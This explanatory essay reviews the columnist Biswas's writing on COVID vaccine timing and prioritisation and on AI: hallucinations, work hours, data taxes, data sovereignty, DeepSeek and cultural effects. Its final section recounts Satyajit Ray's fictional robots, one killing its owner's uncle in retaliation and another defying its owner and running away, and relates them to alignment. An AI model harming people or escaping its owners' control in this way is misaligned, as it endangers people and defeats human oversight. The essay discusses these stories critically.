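In early July 2020 the Indian Council of Medical Research told doctors to speed up trials of a vaccine and proposed launching it by 15 August. BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020) reported that researchers called this impossible because the trials had not started. On 16 July, Biswas explained in *Why vaccines can't be launched overnight* (2020) that a vaccine has to go through three phases of human trials before approval, and that new vaccines normally take 10 to 20 years.

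He also gave grounds for optimism. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, put a candidate's chance of success at perhaps 10%, but there were more than 100 candidates. If 20 of them each had an independent 10% chance, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. With 100, success would be nearly certain. But vaccines that rely on the same biological idea can fail together, so the real odds were lower.

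Biswas thought it reasonable to expect a widely available vaccine in 12 to 18 months. He concluded that "in all likelihood" one might not arrive before the pandemic ended. The UK authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than five months later, according to *Supporting long duration RD programs avoid time* (2021). India began vaccinating on 16 January 2021, as The Wire Science reported, when the pandemic was far from over.

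The timetable of 12 to 18 months was fairly accurate if counted from early 2020, when health officials began giving that estimate. The mistake was to assume that the pandemic would end sooner. Biswas had pointed out that the SARS and Zika epidemics ended before anyone finished a vaccine, but the COVID-19 pandemic did not. He was partly right that vaccines take years, since the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine drew on decades of earlier research.

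India's government started Covid vaccinations with health workers, other frontline workers, people over 50 and younger people with serious illnesses. In *Covid vaccine* (January 2021), Biswas approved of this order. He proposed ranking healthy people under 50 by their risk of dying and vaccinating the top 10% first, then the next 10%, and so on.

He based the idea on an American risk calculator. Its developers had identified 4.3% of the US population who might suffer 48.7% of the deaths, so vaccinating a small group could prevent a large share of them. Biswas tried it out on an imaginary man in a Florida town:

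| Age and health | Risk of death compared with the US average |
|---|---|
| 45, never smoked, no listed illness | 0.26 |
| 45, smoker with heart disease and diabetes | 0.69 |
| 60, never smoked, no listed illness | 1.4 |
| 75, never smoked, no listed illness | 7.1 |
| 75, smoker with heart disease and diabetes | 9.8 |

These numbers weaken the case for an elaborate ranking. The healthy man of 60 has twice the risk of the ill man of 45, so age accounts for most of the risk. Biswas was asking about healthy people under 50, who by definition have little illness to rank them by. Vaccinating them in order of age would be much simpler and would probably save nearly as many lives.

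Biswas also wanted the ranking to take account of people's economic importance, based on their profession. Indonesia had planned to vaccinate people of working age before the elderly, partly because it lacked data on how well its vaccine worked in older people. A combined score would need one weight for lives and another for economic activity, and Biswas left policymakers to choose them. That choice is the hardest part of the proposal, because a high enough weight on the economy would put a healthy 45-year-old in a valued job ahead of a retired person with many times the risk of dying.

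He repeated the proposal almost word for word on 31 March in *A data-driven path to vaccine equity* (2021), updating the age limits to match the government's latest rules. The government did not adopt the proposal. In late April it announced that everyone over 18 would be eligible, although vaccines were already scarce, according to BMJ's *COVID-19 vaccination in India* (2021). The new policy also effectively removed price controls and left states competing for supplies.

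## Columns on artificial intelligence, from 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Biswas wrote about it on 13 January 2023 and has written about AI every year since.

### What chatbots can do

In *ChatGPT vs humans*, Biswas was impressed by ChatGPT's fluency but doubted its understanding. It could write about Christopher Columbus arriving in America in 2015, and when asked for advice on stealing cars, it recommended public transport. But when the broadcaster CNBC asked for the lyrics of a real song, it made some up. Biswas thought people overestimate the short-term effects of such technologies and grossly underestimate the long-term ones.

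His evidence that these systems lack common sense came mostly from GPT-3, an older model. When someone asked it how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two. Biswas acknowledged that OpenAI might have fixed such bugs in ChatGPT. He expected that AI would keep improving but that "a shadow of uncertainty" would remain. That forecast is hard to test because he did not say what the uncertainty was about or what would remove it.

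He was more specific in *How generative AI is beset by hallucinations*, a Tribune column published soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. ChatGPT had told Biswas that Subodh Ghosh and Sunil Gangopadhyay were among the four best-known living Bengali novelists, though both were long dead.

He explained that a chatbot assigns probabilities to possible answers. For the capital of California, he imagined 82.3% for Sacramento, 1.9% for Los Angeles, 1.2% for San Diego and so on. A program that always picks the most likely answer gets this question right every time. One that draws answers at random in those proportions, as chatbots often do to vary their writing, gets it wrong more than one time in six. Neither program checks whether the answer is true, so either can repeat a common mistake instead of giving a little-known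 fact.

Biswas also wrote that hallucinations happen when the AI cannot properly search its database, but a language model has no database of facts to search. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and the model then writes by predicting one word, or part of a word, at a time. His remedy was more research on the pattern-matching algorithm. Better prediction reduces errors, but a model trained to produce plausible text may still generate a wrong answer when it hasn't learned the right one. Giving it a search tool, or training it to respond "I don't know", addresses that problem more directly.

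Biswas supported his doubts with a claim by the linguist Noam Chomsky and his co-authors that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Results from July 2025 contradict that claim. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with written proofs. One of the five asked how many lines of a certain kind an arrangement could contain, and a full solution had to prove every other number impossible. A mathematical proof is poor evidence of everyday common sense, though, and Biswas's warning about false statements has held up better. Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations* reports that large language models still sometimes invent things, from small errors to absurd claims.

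### The three-hour working day

In November 2023 Elon Musk told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI would eventually make all jobs unnecessary. Biswas replied in *AI and the global job market* with the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that within a century people would need to work only three hours a day, or 15 hours a week. Biswas found this more likely, or at least more desirable, and thought a world without any work "might be more dystopian than utopian". He argued that new technologies have always moved some work from people to machines, and that AI could also create new jobs.

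Biswas bases much of his argument on other people's forecasts, which range from a four-day week to a single five-hour day and differ too much to support any particular number. He also cites a 2019 study led by Brendan Burchell of Cambridge, which found that people got the full mental health benefit of paid work from eight hours a week. The study suggests that people could be content with much less work, but not that they could afford it.

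Keynes's forecast depends on people becoming more productive and taking the gain as free time. If someone who works 40 hours a week becomes 2.7 times as productive, 15 hours will produce as much as before. But the worker, or the employer, may prefer 40 hours and 2.7 times the output. The economist Kaushik Basu makes a similar objection in *What Keynes’ Famous 1930 Essay Got Right and Wrong* (2024). Productivity rose over the past century without bringing more leisure for everyone, and the wealthy work more than ever. AI could raise productivity again without changing that.

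In the financial daily Mint in January 2025, Biswas returned to Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour work week. *We should all look forward to a 90-hour work-month* suggests that AI may help fulfil it by around 2030, although 90 hours a month is about 21 hours a week, still well above 15. Biswas notes that more than 90% of the businesses in a 2022 British trial of the four-day week kept it afterwards, but firms that join such a trial are probably the ones it suits best.

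The investment firm Marcellus quotes a later column on the same theme without giving its date. The column is probably from 2026, because Biswas writes that Henry Ford adopted the five-day week "a century ago", and Ford did so in 1926. By then Biswas was surer that a future without jobs "would be" more dystopian than utopian. He argued that robots are still expensive and that workplaces are adopting AI more slowly than expected. He also reused a 2023 remark by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, that people should worry about AI and jobs "over a 50-year period", but a remark that old is weak evidence about AI in 2026. The Ford example also counts partly against him, since the five-day week is still largely in place after a century of rising productivity.

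### Taxing data

In *Making a case for levying tax on data collection*, the oldest column on The Tribune's list of his work, Biswas argued that organisations gather far more data than they can use, at great expense, and that the excess can make their analysis worse. The more variables a data set has, the more pairs of them will seem related by chance. 1,000 unrelated variables form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and a test at the usual 5% level will wrongly flag about 25,000 of them. Doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples the number of false alarms.

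As a remedy, he discussed a data tax, an idea he took from others. In the 2020 film *The Social Dilemma*, a former Google employee suggests metering data like household water. The state would measure the data a company collects and processes, and charge for each unit. According to the Tax Policy Center, a US research group, such a tax would resemble a carbon tax. It would be based on the volume of data, regardless of the data's value or the company's earnings, so companies would have a reason to collect less. Biswas did not suggest a rate or say who should meter the data.

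A 2021 bill in New York proposed charging by the person instead. Data collectors would have paid a monthly tax for each consumer in the state, starting at five cents, according to Tax Journal's *Taxing data*. At that rate, a company with data on 10 million New Yorkers would owe $6 million a year. This is simpler than metering, but a company would pay the same whether it knew one fact about each customer or a thousand, so the tax would do little about the excess that worries Biswas.

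Metering is also badly suited to the statistical problem. Adding variables to a data set multiplies the false alarms, whereas adding people weakens chance correlations and makes real ones easier to detect. A tax on volume would discourage both kinds of growth. It would also charge much more for an hour of video than for a list of patients' diagnoses, although the list is far more sensitive.

Statisticians can reduce false alarms more easily by demanding stronger evidence. Dividing the 5% threshold by 499,500 gives about one in 10 million, which leaves at most a 5% chance of even one false alarm among all the pairs. However, they will also miss more relationships that are real but weak.

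A data tax would also be politically difficult. India has withdrawn its 2% tax on e-commerce operators and its 6% tax on online advertising, which raised little money, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taxing AI necessary to compensate displaced workers*. American companies strongly resisted paying those taxes, which were on revenue, and a data tax would hit many of the same companies.

Biswas also brought ISI's founder into the subject, in a column for The Hindu titled *Mahalanobis in the era of Big Data and AI*.

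### Who controls the data

By late 2024 Biswas was writing about which country's laws should apply to data. His Tribune column *How data sovereignty is redefining digital governance* begins with Edward Snowden's revelation that the US National Security Agency was tapping the servers of large internet companies. Data sovereignty is the claim that a country should control data produced by its people and institutions. Biswas considers it crucial for privacy and for India's national and economic security.

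Biswas says data are subject to the laws of both the country that generates them and the country that stores them. But those laws can conflict. He points to a US surveillance law, renewed in April 2024, that lets American companies give the government foreign customers' communications without a warrant. Moving the servers to India might not prevent this if an American company still runs them. He offers no rule for settling such conflicts and ends by asking whether data sovereignty and AI can coexist.

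In *Legal framework to protect digital data must be flexible* (The Tribune, early 2025), Biswas describes how India has repeatedly changed its policy on data localisation, which means keeping data inside the country. A 2019 bill would have made companies keep copies of sensitive data in India and stopped them from exporting "critical" data, which it did not define. The government withdrew the bill in 2022. Under the data protection act of 2023, the government would only name the territories where Indians' personal data could not be sent. Its draft rules of 2025 then brought localisation back, probably for the largest technology companies.

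Biswas wanted a concrete law urgently, but he also wanted it to adapt "easily and continuously" to changes in technology, trade and geopolitics. Those aims conflict because companies need stable rules before they build storage systems, and the government was already considering a two-year transition. Meta and Google had objected to strict localisation even without the prospect of further changes.

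A law that is easy to adjust also gives more power to the officials who adjust it, and so offers weaker protection against them. As Biswas notes, the act already gives the government broad exemptions, on grounds that include public order and national security. Localisation puts more data within officials' reach.

### DeepSeek and AI sovereignty

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek shook American technology firms with a chatbot that it had reportedly built cheaply. OpenAI began investigating whether DeepSeek had used its models without permission for distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers to a large number of questions. In *DeepSeek’s rise spurs debate on data ethics*, published in The Tribune, Biswas called distillation common practice and "not precisely stealing", and noted that newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI for training on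 their work without permission.

The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but both companies could be in the wrong. Whether OpenAI infringed copyright is a separate question from whether DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms of service. Biswas hoped the dispute would lead to global rules on AI's use of data, but did not say what they should permit. Limits on distillation would be hard to enforce, because a company that distils a model can look much like any other heavy user.

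The low cost also needs qualifying, because DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for training its V3 model leaves out earlier research and experiments, as Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* explains. The figure is the price of 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour.

India's information technology minister planned to host DeepSeek on Indian servers to resolve privacy concerns. That could keep users' data in India, but the country would still depend on a foreign model. Biswas wrote about this kind of dependence in late 2025 in *AI sovereignty*, a paywalled column in The Tribune. According to the public summary, AI sovereignty, a country's ability to control its AI technologies independently, may be an "Achilles' heel" for many middle-income countries. The summary does not mention a remedy.

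Building competitive models at home would give countries more control, but few can do it. Kapoor and Saad cite a Stanford count of notable AI models from 2024, with 40 from the United States and 15 from China. They say India cannot yet compete. For most middle-income countries, running foreign models on domestic servers may be the most control they can get for now.

### Books, music and companionship

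Biswas's Business Standard columns on AI are mostly about culture. In *AI edition of books* (April 2024), he asked whether AI should finish novels their authors left incomplete. He thought this could bring pleasure and profit, but also saw unsettled questions about originality and the rights of the dead. He proposed no rule, and ended by mentioning AI's bias and hallucinations and another "shade of uncertainty".

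His main example is a story about Twitter in the style of Jerome K. Jerome, who died in 1927. The artist Mario Klingemann produced it with GPT-3, and Biswas wondered whether an AI continuation of Dickens might likewise mention the internet. But Klingemann chose the anachronism himself when he supplied the title, *The Importance of Being on Twitter*. Hallucination is also a smaller problem when AI finishes a novel than in Biswas's other examples. An invented ending can be bad or out of character, but it can't be false in the way that a list of living novelists is false if it includes a dead one.

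By late 2025 he sounded more protective. The summary of *Art, books and awards* in The Tribune, also behind a paywall, says that "we must shield human creativity" until AI becomes a new form of art. The column opens with two books disqualified from New Zealand's top fiction prize because their covers used AI-generated art. Neither author had used AI in the writing, so the case shows that such protection can be crude.

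His March 2026 column on AI music is known only from its summary in Business Standard, which describes a fear that AI will consume all existing art, churn out garbage without limit and push artists into poverty. AI music is already being produced in large volumes. By April 2026 the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than 44% of its new music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Saregama MD calls for DSPs to assign ‘no value’ to AI-generated music*.

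The effect on incomes is probably much smaller than that share suggests, because services pay for plays, not uploads. If AI tracks get 1% of the plays paid from a royalty pool, other artists lose about 1% of the pool. Deezer says up to 85% of plays of these tracks are fraudulent, and it doesn't pay for those. The managing director of Saregama, an Indian record label, wants services to pay no royalties on AI music. Artists could still lose work that never reaches a streaming service, such as writing music for advertisements.

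In May 2026 Biswas wrote about loneliness and chatbots. According to the column's summary, the only part that is public, people are becoming lonelier while AI becomes more emotionally developed, so they may come to depend on it more. The evidence is mixed. The Mainstream, an Indian periodical, describes an experiment in which chatbots temporarily reduced loneliness, and a study of more than 1,000 people in which the heaviest users of AI companions tended to have fewer offline relationships. The study does not show whether the chatbots displaced friends or attracted people who already had few.

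Business Standard lists no AI column by Biswas from July to October 2026. The undated column on Musk and jobs could be from the second half of the year, but no other AI column of his from those months has been found.

### Ray's robots and loss of control

Biswas comes closest to discussing loss of control when he writes about the science fiction of the filmmaker Satyajit Ray. In his January 2023 column, he recalls Ray's story about Compu, a computer that eventually rebels. He asks whether chatbots might do the same and answers, "Maybe not anytime soon, one hopes."

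He went further in May 2025 in *Satyajit Ray's timeless AI conundrum still echoes in today's world*, which discusses Ray's 1976 story "Anukul". In the story, a man called Nikunja rents a robot servant but runs short of money. When his uncle slaps the robot, it kills the uncle with an electric shock, and Nikunja inherits a fortune. Biswas reads the killing as apparent retaliation that also solves Nikunja's money problem. He says a 2017 film of the story looks at the idea of building machines sensitive to human values, and asks whether the robot is one. That is close to the question of alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, though he does not use the term.

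He also compares another of Ray's robots, which behaves erratically and eventually runs away, to chatbots that give false or racist answers. The comparison blurs the important difference between a robot that acts against its owner's wishes and a chatbot that can give a false answer without any aim of its own.

Biswas says that Ray's stories encourage readers to think about a possible dystopian future with AI. He does not estimate how likely such a future is or propose safeguards against it. His columns on chatbots, data and books do not discuss AI as a threat to human survival, but this is not evidence that he considers the danger small.
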